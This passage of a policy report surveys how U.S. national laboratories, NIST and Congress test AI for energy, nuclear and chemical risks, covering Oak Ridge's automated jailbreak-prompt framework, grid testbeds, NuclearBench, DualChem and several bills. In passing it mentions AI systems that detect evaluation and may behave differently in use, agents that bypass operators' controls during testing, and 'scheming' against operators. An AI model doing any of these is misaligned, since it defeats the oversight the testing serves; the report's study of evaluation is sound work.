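The Photon framework can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. If a kind of prompt works once in 10,000 tries, Photon would almost certainly find it within an hour, whereas a human tester who tried 100 prompts of that kind would probably miss it.

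Oak Ridge also reports that Photon keeps 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time. That is impressive engineering, but the figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. The laboratory's account doesn't include how many prompts worked or on which models, and it describes no test of a model that runs energy equipment.

### Emulated grids at Sandia and a real one in Idaho

A model's wrong answer may do a great deal of harm if equipment acts on it, or none if other equipment corrects for it. Testers need a grid, or something that behaves like one, to find out which would happen.

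Sandia is building such environments in its Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS) project. CESER funds the project through Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS), a program that began in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the program's three aims: to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI, to use AI for defense, and to protect the AI that energy systems use. STAISYS mainly serves the third aim.

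Sandia's researchers plan to put AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them. An emulation imitates the control computers and their network closely enough for a tester to attack them much as a hacker would. The researchers will work out realistic threats and the sequence of steps in each attack, then run many experiments to estimate the damage and the uncertainty about it. A single experiment could mislead them, because an attack that causes a blackout on a hot afternoon might do nothing on a mild night.

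Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, dated August 2026, gives these goals but no test results. Three other Sandia projects with AI-FORTS funding build AI for defense. One of them, CyPhyAI, is meant to choose responses to an attack and may carry some out by itself, so it would be a good candidate for this kind of test.

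Sandia has worked on emulation for years, for example with its *SCEPTRE* system, but any emulation leaves something out. According to Sandia Lab News, a Sandia team that developed an AI system for controlling voltage tested it first in computer simulation, then on real grid hardware in a laboratory, and then in field demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Each step is more expensive than the last but can expose faults that earlier ones can't.

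Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can carry up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage used on transmission lines. It plans to use the grid in a program called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), which Huffman (2025) describes in *TAIGR*. The laboratory is especially concerned that an operator might follow AI advice that sounds plausible but is wrong. At the program's first workshop, many grid equipment companies admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. DOE funded a project to start addressing this problem. Participation in TAIGR is voluntary, and the program was still working out its test procedures in August 2025.

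### NuclearBench and the limits of a good score

Idaho has also worked with Atomic Canyon, a startup that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, to make a benchmark for AI in nuclear power. When they announced the work in September 2025, they promised the "first comprehensive benchmark suite" of its kind, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues had already published a nuclear benchmark from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *NuclearQA* (2023), so whether the new suite is the first depends on what counts as "comprehensive".

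The result, NuclearBench, came out in November 2026. It has 280 questions and scores answers for accuracy and for faithfulness to source documents. Faithfulness matters because many nuclear AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a model writes an answer from the results.

An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model gives the correct pressure limit for a valve but cites a manual that doesn't contain it, the answer is accurate but unfaithful, and an engineer can't check it against the manual. If the model correctly quotes a manual that the plant replaced last year, the answer is faithful but wrong.

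Both scores would be useful to a company choosing a tool to search its records, but much less useful for judging whether a plant would be safe with the tool in use. The benchmark covers answers to questions, while safe operation also depends on what people do with an answer, how quickly they need it, and whether they notice when it is wrong.

The small number of questions also limits what the test can show. Even if a model answered all 280 correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as about 1.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a plant whose staff asked 200 such questions a day would get about two wrong answers a day. Most would probably be harmless, but nuclear plants have to guard against rare and serious mistakes, and an average over 280 questions is a poor way to find those.

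A good score is also not evidence that the tool could withstand an attack. Someone who added a false procedure to the document collection could cause the tool to give an answer that was faithful to the documents but dangerous to follow.

People are starting to use such tools. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported in August that Atomic Canyon was rolling out an assistant to help plant workers use operating records. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describe efforts to use language models to write nuclear licensing documents. Atomic Canyon sells the kind of product its benchmark measures, so a buyer has reason to want someone else's test as well.

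### What 98% and 70% leave out

In a hypothetical example, a utility is considering a model that labels each reading from its grid "normal" or "fault". A laboratory tests the model on 1,000 readings, 300 of which are real faults. The model labels 98% of the readings correctly, but 70% when the testers tamper with the data.

The drop is clearly bad, but the utility can't use it to predict what would happen in an attack. Here are two different ways to get 70%. The last column is based on a cost of $1 million in damage for each missed fault and $1,000 to send out a crew for each false alarm.

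| Test | Faults missed (of 300) | False alarms (of 700 normal readings) | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 6 | 14 | 98% | $6.0 million |
| Attack that hides faults | 300 | 0 | 70% | $300 million |
| Attack that causes false alarms | 0 | 300 | 70% | $0.3 million |

In the attack that hides faults, the model labels everything "normal" and is useless, yet it still scores 70% because most of the readings really are normal. The attack that causes false alarms costs less than the model's errors on ordinary data. (This ignores the danger that operators who get hundreds of false alarms will start to ignore the real ones.)

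Real announcements can have the same problem. ExecutiveGov relays a DOE report that C2E2, a Sandia tool, detects and locates cyber threats with 95% accuracy, but a utility would also need to know how many of the errors are missed attacks. Government assessments have often lacked such information too. In 2024 GAO examined 17 federal assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure, and none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish that work in March 2027, according to GAO.

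The utility also needs to know what the testers allowed the attacker to do. If they let the attacker study the model's code and alter every sensor at once, 70% may be too pessimistic. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a study from a university laboratory in Oklahoma, reports that a system for detecting attacks scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. The score fell to 0.88 when the researchers tested the system on data from a later period than its training data, which is how a utility would use it. Two strong attacks lowered the score to 0.67 and 0.34, but the researchers say nobody could realistically carry out those attacks on a grid. A more realistic attack, which had to obey the physics of a 14-bus grid, exposed the same pattern of weakness.

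Keeping a model's details secret isn't a complete defense. *QSTAformer* (2025) tested attacks on a model that judges whether a grid's voltage will stay stable. One method cut the model's accuracy to around 20%, even when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the model. Training the model on examples of attacks brought accuracy back to at least 95%, although methods other than the three studied might still work.

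Suppose a competing product scores 95% on ordinary data and 90% under attack. It may well be the better choice, even though its average accuracy would be higher only if the utility were under attack more than 13% of the time, which no utility expects. An attacker can choose when to strike, and one hidden fault during a heat wave, when the grid has no spare capacity, could do more damage than a year of ordinary errors.

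The harm a mistake causes depends on the fallback. If separate protective equipment catches 95% of the faults that the model misses, the attack that hides faults leaves 15 undetected instead of 300, and the cost falls from $300 million to $15 million. If that equipment relies on the same falsified readings, it may catch none of them. An operator who can run the grid without the model is another fallback, but only if the operator notices the problem and has kept in practice.

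## How can a laboratory's test become part of a government standard?

Livermore, Oak Ridge, Sandia and Idaho each test AI for energy systems in their own way, so a utility can't assume that good scores from two laboratories mean the same thing. A standard would get different testers to measure the same thing in the same way. NIST specializes in measurement, but it can't force anyone to follow its advice.

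### Tests, guidelines, standards and laws

People use the word "standard" for several things that differ in who writes them and whether anyone has to obey them.

| Kind | What it is | Example | NIST's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A set of tasks that someone runs on particular models | The 600 chemistry questions in DualChem | Runs some tests and helps others build them |
| Measurement method | A procedure that testers can apply to many tests | A way to calculate the uncertainty of a score | Develops methods |
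| Guideline | Advice on doing a kind of work well | NIST's draft AI 800-2, on benchmarks for language models | Writes guidelines |
| Voluntary consensus standard | A text that the members of a standards organization agree on | An ISO/IEC standard on AI testing | Contributes drafts |
| Legal requirement | A rule in a law, regulation or contract | Security controls that a federal contract demands | Imposes none, but others can make its documents binding |

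NIST tries to influence consensus standards by writing "zero drafts", which it offers to standards organizations as starting points. In 2025 it released a detailed outline of a zero draft on AI testing, which it wants to fit with the standards of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. A March 2026 progress update (NIST, 2026) still listed the full text as a next step. NIST also expects the drafts to change once a standards organization takes them up, so a laboratory's method that was included in a draft might change substantially by the final version.

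A guideline can become binding much faster through government purchasing. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, which federal procurement rules require contractors to implement. Something similar could happen with AI tests. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST agreed in March 2026 to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, evaluate AI models and write checklists they can adopt. If such a checklist included a laboratory's method, the method could affect which AI products agencies buy, even without a new law.

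### Defining what the test measures

The most relevant NIST guideline is AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a draft on January 30, 2026. It is for technical staff who run automated benchmarks on language models, and it divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. There is no public sign of a final version, but the draft has already had influence abroad. NIST (2026) stated in February that a preliminary consensus in an international network of nine countries and the EU reflected many of NIST's efforts, including this draft.

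*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2.

Evaluators should start by writing down what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. "Nuclear risk" is too vague to measure, but they could measure "the share of these engineering problems that the model solves within ten attempts." That definition also makes clear that the test doesn't cover, say, smuggling. The network recommends measuring each skill separately. If a grid test requires a model to read a diagram and then diagnose a fault, a low score could mean that the model is bad at either one.

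For dangerous capabilities, the definition also has to include who is trying to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the actor seeking it, what that actor can already do, and which obstacle the model removes. The actor's existing abilities matter because a model that explains uranium enrichment clearly may greatly help a student but not a government that already runs centrifuges.

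AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. For other kinds of assessment, such as a test of an AI adviser in a control room, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing a custom evaluation. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6.

### Showing that the score tracks the risk

A dangerous-capability test is valid if a higher score means that the model could do more harm. Showing this is the hardest step, because evaluators can't check scores against a record of attacks. They need indirect evidence, such as experts' judgment of which tasks hold attackers back, or a trial in which people attempt a similar but harmless task.

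*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing whether models can recall facts instead of how they respond to realistic misuse. It also criticizes automated graders, which often lack the scientific knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. The network recommends checking an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. A weapons laboratory is well placed to do this. Its designers could grade 100 answers without seeing the automated scores, then check how often their grades differ from those scores.

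The network also warns that automating grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score. A multiple-choice question about physics is easy to score, but an expert may need several hours to judge whether a design would work.

A valid test can also go out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak performers. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. If a standard had fixed the questions a few years ago, many scores would now be nearly perfect. It makes more sense to standardize how testers choose and retire questions.

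Even a good test before release may not predict what happens afterward. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The report therefore recommends continuing to measure AI systems after deployment.

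### Getting the same result twice

A result is reproducible if another team can get the same result by following the same procedure. That team needs to know the exact model version, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

Suppose that one laboratory asks a model a plain question and reports a score of 40%, while another gives it a search tool and a better prompt and reports 65%. Neither has made a mistake, because the lower score may be a fair estimate of what a casual user would get, while the higher one is closer to what a skilled attacker would get. The network's solution is to always keep the scoring the same but let testers adapt their prompts to each model when they want to measure its capabilities. Testers should then document every change and its effect.

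Testers also need to run the same task more than once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 frontier models, in which the same AI agent often got different results on the same task. The researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to require repeated runs instead of leaving them optional.

Repeated attempts can change the meaning of a score. Two models might each answer 70 of 100 dangerous questions correctly in a single run, and so look equally dangerous. But one always fails the same 30 questions, while the other has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If an attacker asks every question five times, the first model still answers only 70 correctly, while the second answers almost all of them correctly at least once, because 1 − 0.3⁵ is about 99.8%.

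### Stating the uncertainty and setting a threshold

According to the Princeton researchers, the draft of AI 800-2 identifies two sources of random variation in a score. The model may answer the same question differently if asked again, and the score might have been different if the evaluator had written other questions.

The choice of questions adds uncertainty to a test result only when the result is used to make a claim about more than those questions. If a model answers 67% of 600 questions correctly and the questions stand in for a whole field, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 71%. Even that interval is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of the field, and experts seldom write questions that way.

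Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, tests a more elaborate approach, generalized linear mixed models, using 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks. These statistical models can account for differences between questions as well as between AI models. NIST found that in many cases they estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. A laboratory could use this method on secret questions and publish the uncertainty without publishing the questions.

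A test can show clearly that AI helps without showing precisely how much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. For a novice who would otherwise be right 5% of the time, this means an accuracy between about 12% and 27%. A government that had set its limit at 20% couldn't tell whether the model exceeded it.

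A threshold needs a rule for close cases. Suppose a government wants extra safeguards on any model whose true accuracy is 70% or more. A model that scores 67% on 600 questions might still have a true accuracy of 70% or more. If the rule requires the whole confidence interval to be below 70%, the model needs to score about 66% or less. With 2,400 questions, a score of 68% would be low enough. A strict rule with a short test will impose safeguards on some models that don't need them, while a lenient rule will miss some that do.

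Laboratory scientists can estimate how often each mistake would happen, but they can't decide by themselves which is worse. That is a policy decision, and the people who make it should be accountable for it.

### The conflict between secrecy and standardization

Outsiders can find mistakes in a published test. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a well-known customer service benchmark that made some AI agents look overconfident when they were right. If 5% of the answers in a classified key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%, and outsiders could not find out why.

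The draft of AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators share details of their tests, consider reporting results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, release transcripts. The Princeton researchers strongly support releasing transcripts, which let them find serious errors that can't be seen in a final score. But NNSA can't publish a transcript in which a weapons scientist presses a model for design details. A classified test can therefore follow most of NIST's advice on running an evaluation but little of its advice on sharing one.

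Publishing everything isn't an option either, because published questions can help attackers and end up in training data. Keller and colleagues list the effect of publishing benchmarks on later testing among the questions that measurement scientists still have to answer. There are at least four partial remedies:

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
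| Held-out questions | Scores, and perhaps a few sample questions | That the hidden questions are good and haven't leaked |
| Harmless proxy tasks | Everything | That skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the dangerous one |
| Published method, secret content | The design, scoring rule and statistics | The questions and the answer key |
| Cleared reviewers | Who the reviewers are and what they concluded | The reviewers' competence and independence |

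Held-out questions are the simplest remedy, but they become less effective with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test of 600 questions, and each would really get about half of such questions right. If luck affects each version separately, the best score will be nearly 4 percentage points too high on average. A developer that repeatedly keeps only the best version, changes it a little and resubmits it will gradually fit the model to the test without seeing the questions. Testers can limit submissions or replace the questions regularly. They also need to consider where the model runs, because a developer that runs it on its own computers could record the questions.

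**Harmless proxy tasks**, such as Los Alamos's task of getting *E. coli* to make proinsulin, are the easiest to standardize because any competent laboratory can repeat them, but they may not measure the dangerous ability they stand in for. A weapons laboratory could help by giving the same models a public proxy test and a classified one, and publishing only how closely the rankings agreed. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the models had similar general ability, because newer models are better at nearly everything and almost any two science tests will rank an old model below a new one.

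**Publishing a test's method but keeping its content secret** lets outsiders criticize the design, for example if the test has too few questions or a biased grader. NIST has already turned closed testing into public advice. With NSA and CISA, it issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices draw partly on CAISI's secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This advice is useful without the test data, but a test score depends on the answer key.

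Reviewers with security clearances can check a random sample of the answer key. If they examined 59 answers and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the answers were wrong, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. They could also rerun part of the test from the written instructions to see whether the instructions are complete. But few people know enough about nuclear weapons to do this, and many of them work for the laboratories whose tests they would review.

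For nuclear tests, publishing the method and using reviewers with security clearances seems the best available choice, because the answers have to stay secret anyway. Biology tests can rely more on proxy tasks, since working with harmless organisms requires many of the same skills as working with dangerous ones. For tests of grid models, laboratories could publish nearly everything but withhold the specific attacks so that vendors couldn't train against them.

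### DualChem: a benchmark from a company

Scale AI and CAISI used the held-out approach for DualChem, which Scale released on October 28, 2026. They have been partners since February 2025 under an agreement that lets the government and a company do research together. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked which national security field to start with and the government chose chemistry.

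PhD-level evaluators reviewed DualChem's 600 questions, which cover topics such as designing molecules and procedures for making them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, unlike the openly harmful requests that earlier benchmarks concentrated on.

Scale also compared how risky the models and experts judged each question to be, and found large differences. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and a high risk, but found no such pattern. This finding may be more useful to a developer than the accuracy figures because it points to a problem in the safeguards that the developer could fix.

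The accuracy figures, about 50% for a typical model and 67% for the best of roughly 30, are harder to interpret. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, described the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but researchers can measure uplift only by testing people, not by scoring a model on expert-written questions. FedScoop also reported no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous and no score for human chemists, so it is unclear whether 67% is impressive. CAISI would have to do more work on validity before it could recommend DualChem to other agencies as a measure of chemical risk.

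DualChem shows that a national laboratory isn't the only possible source of a government test. Fenkell said that Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about. That may well be true of fields where the company can hire experts freely, but it is less plausible for nuclear weapons. Scale also builds testing systems for private companies, so the government would need to know whether Scale was testing its own customers' models. Federal rules require laboratories that are FFRDCs to stay free of such conflicts.

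### NIST's testbed for hidden data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, is a more general way to run held-out tests. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. An organization with useful data submits a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data that the developers never see. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), NIST will publish each model's name and scores, the metric and the uncertainty.

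The program is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests are image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), and none measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually but hasn't set dates for the later phases.

A national laboratory could use AITE to turn a private dataset into a shared test. Idaho, for example, could submit readings from its test grid and ask models to find the faults. Vendors would then get comparable scores, and the laboratory wouldn't have to build the infrastructure or give away its data. But participation is voluntary, so a vendor with a poor product can stay away.

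AITE can't take classified data, however. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That could cover many grid tests and some chemistry and biology, but not Restricted Data. NIST also warns users not to expect similar results on new data or treat a score as a government endorsement, so ranking first on one AITE task isn't enough reason for a utility to buy a model.

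### The profiles that DOE and NIST planned

In their 2024 memorandum, DOE and NIST planned to adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to CBRN risks and to AI for science. NIST calls such an adaptation a profile. The framework is general advice for any organization that builds or uses AI. A CBRN profile could have added specifics, such as when a developer should bring in cleared experts or which results it should report to the government. It would have been the most direct way to get the laboratories' knowledge into a NIST guideline.

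There is no public sign that the two departments issued either profile. NIST didn't include one in its March 2026 overview of its AI guidelines, although it included a planned profile on AI and cybersecurity, which adapts a different NIST framework. NIST's recent AI announcements, as of early December, don't mention either profile. This is fairly good evidence that no public profile exists, but not proof, because neither list is complete. The departments could also have written a profile without publishing it.

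NIST may have been waiting for the AI RMF to be revised. The AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and in March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version as future work. A profile of the old version might have needed rewriting almost immediately. NIST has given no explanation.

In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute published a second draft of general advice for developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse AI models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes this advice as a set of best practices. The laboratories could also contribute to CAISI's new draft on uplift studies. Los Alamos has already published detailed advice on designing such studies and could send it to NIST before comments close in February 2027.

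The profile for scientific AI has a somewhat better chance than the one for CBRN. In August 2026, NIST signed a new memorandum with DOE's Office of Science to advance AI work under the Genesis Mission, as ExecutiveGov reported. But the Office of Science doesn't oversee the weapons laboratories, so NIST would still need NNSA's cooperation to write a profile that covers nuclear risk properly.

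## What have lawmakers and policy groups recommended?

NIST can't require NNSA to help write a guideline, and neither agency can require a developer to hand over a model. Congress could require both. Its members have proposed several ways to use the national laboratories for AI testing. The mildest proposal would create shared facilities that companies could use voluntarily, and the strictest would make testing compulsory, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Policy groups have written more about NIST's testing center and NSA than about the laboratories, but some of their plans involve using the laboratories' computers or copying their legal structure.

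None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

### Testbeds that DOE and NIST would share

The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a pilot program to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for AI. It sets this timetable:

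1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce and DOE sign an agreement that gives NIST access to DOE's staff and facilities.
2. Within another 90 days, Commerce sets up a working group of up to ten people from government, companies and universities.
3. Within a year after that, the group writes a strategy for measuring qualities such as reliability, privacy and a system's tendency to leak data. Commerce publishes it.
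4. Within two years of the bill becoming law, NIST and DOE build testbeds that follow the strategy.

If everybody used all the time allowed, the strategy would be ready after about 21 months, leaving three months to build the testbeds.

The sponsors mainly argue that DOE has resources that other agencies lack. *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a summary of an earlier version from the Office of Sen. Luján, describes DOE as the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI systems. NIST would contribute its experience in managing AI risk. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, Ben Ray Luján said it would help the government use the laboratories' talent (Office of Sen. Risch, 2025). Four of the five sponsors represent states with a DOE laboratory (New Mexico, Idaho, Tennessee and Illinois),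 so they also have local reasons to support the bill.

DOE and NIST already agreed in 2024 to share testbeds, but either can leave that agreement with 30 days' notice. The bill would require them to keep an agreement in place and reassess it every two years. It wouldn't guarantee NIST much access, because the Secretary of Energy would decide how much NIST needed, and it authorizes no money.

A bigger problem is that the pilot covers only AI systems that federal agencies use. The earlier version of the bill provided for classified testbeds and tests to prevent misuse, but the 2025 text mentions neither. The program could help an agency choose a reliable assistant, but it would do little to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025).

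The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a broader testbed program. Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in February with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and two other senators. DOE and NIST would have a year to set up a joint program with the laboratories, other agencies and companies. They would give priority to finding security weaknesses and use classified testbeds at the laboratories where necessary. The tests would cover hacking by autonomous systems, CBRN threats and threats to critical infrastructure. DOE and NIST would also have to design versions that need little computing power, so that organizations without a supercomputer could run them.

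The bill would let companies volunteer their models for testing. To reassure them, it would allow only the company and NIST to see material that the company marked as confidential. Taken literally, this would stop a Los Alamos scientist from seeing the confidential details of a model that the laboratory was testing. DOE and NIST could share aggregated information that didn't identify the company, but testers usually need specifics. An amendment that added cleared laboratory staff to the clause would fix this. The reliance on volunteers is harder to fix, because a developer that suspects its model is dangerous can decline to take part. There is no public sign that the Senate has voted on the bill.

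In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included a similar program in a House draft called the Great American AI Act. DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation would run it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later split the 269-page draft into separate bills that were easier to send to the right committees. Several cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

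### The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024

The most expensive proposal for the laboratories was the Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill that failed. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly to develop AI for science, energy and national security. At least eight laboratories, or groups within them, would have been chosen by competition to become AI research centers.

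The bill also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. DOE would have drawn up a list of dangerous abilities in consultation with NSA, the Commerce Department and others. The list had to include helping to produce nuclear weapons information, writing malware that could threaten critical infrastructure, and deceiving a human operator. The sponsors argued that DOE's collection of open and classified scientific data was unrivaled, and that the laboratories had decades of experience with the underlying computer science.

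But the bill guaranteed no money for testing. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year, so the eight centers would have cost at least $240 million. At least 10% of the total, another $240 million, would have gone to education and training. The bill set no minimum for the risk program, so DOE could have spent the rest on building models and computers. Congress would have received a yearly report on spending and findings, which might have revealed any neglect of testing, but only after a year. The laboratories would also have been building advanced AI while evaluating its risks, a possible conflict of interest.

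A Senate committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full Senate, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. In September 2024, House members introduced their own version, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The government has since pursued a large AI program for science, the Genesis Mission, without either bill. In July 2026, the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the program across several agencies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

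### DOE as a compulsory evaluator

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would give DOE far more power over developers than any of the testbed bills.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. With 20,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, that would take about two months. DOE could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law.

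Every developer of a covered system would have to take part in DOE's testing program. If DOE asked, the developer would have to supply:

- the system's code and training data;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its design and training.

A developer that refused, or released a covered system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill sets no maximum.

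DOE would have 90 days to start the program. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and their jailbreaks would have to be at least as good as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would receive a formal report on its system. Within 360 days, DOE would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

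Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to submit their models for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. But release wouldn't depend on the results. If DOE found that a model could help terrorists build a weapon, a developer that had cooperated fully could still sell it. The senators say the program is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation, which is a sensible reason to start with testing.

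It is also doubtful that DOE should do all of this testing. Besides weapons and threats to infrastructure, the bill has DOE measure the likelihood of "scheming" (a system deceiving its operators) and of serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. DOE's experience with nuclear weapons is little help in predicting effects on employment. The bill never mentions the national laboratories and authorizes no money, and 90 days is very little time. Even for nuclear evaluations, which DOE knows best, NNSA was still short of the infrastructure to do them rapidly in late 2025, according to the fund that paid to improve that infrastructure.

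The bill takes some of these problems into account. DOE could use outside assessors, and its plan for Congress could recommend more money, a new office or a new agency to take over the work.

The compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. A model for designing biological molecules may need far less computing than a general chatbot and still be dangerous. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The rule is easy to apply because counting operations requires no testing, but Congress would have to pass another law each time the number needed changing.

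The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

### A narrower version for nuclear risk

Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act in the House on July 27, 2026. The bill avoids the problem of expertise by limiting the program to nuclear risk. According to its full title, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would direct NNSA to establish the program. Researchers at the laboratories would test models before the public could use them, Deseret News (2026) reported.

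The program would look for the causes of an "AI nuclear incident". According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), that term covers:

- information or help from an AI system that would probably serve to make, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully;
- an AI system producing Restricted Data;
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
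- terrorists or a foreign adversary getting into such a system or interfering with it;
- scheming by an AI system about nuclear weapons, material or facilities.

This is broader than NNSA's testing of Claude, which mainly covered whether people could use it to help develop weapons. The laboratories would need different tests for the third and fourth items, because an AI system without knowledge of bomb design could still cause an accident at a plant.

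The bill would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The Deseret News article on KSL says developers could also qualify based on computing power. It gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second", but "per second" is probably a mistake, since that would measure a computer's speed rather than the size of a training run. DOE would report to Congress within a year on the trends and risks it had found and on whether more laws were needed, then update the report annually until the program ended after seven years.

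Maloy argues that the laboratories already employ the world's leading nuclear security experts, so the government should use them before a crisis. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the Deseret News that the bill wouldn't slow innovation because it provides for research and doesn't put "guardrails" on anyone. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill similarly requires developers to cooperate with the test but doesn't require them to pass it.

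The newspaper also asked Caprio about smaller companies. The bill's spending threshold might exempt a developer that had spent $1.9 billion, even if its model knew as much physics as a larger developer's. In reply, Caprio cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that he said had asked American models millions of questions and recorded their answers. If smaller developers learn from larger ones in this way, tests of the larger developers' models give some warning of what the smaller developers' models will be able to do, but they don't show whether those models have working safeguards. NNSA would also find it hard to get a model from an uncooperative foreign developer.

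The bill went to a House committee in July, and the House has not passed it.

### A stronger center at Commerce

Several proposals would leave the Commerce Department in charge and expand the testing center at NIST. The most detailed is a Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It uses figures from mid-2025, when the center was called CAISI and had a budget of $10 million. The memo proposes a much larger "CAISI+", which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

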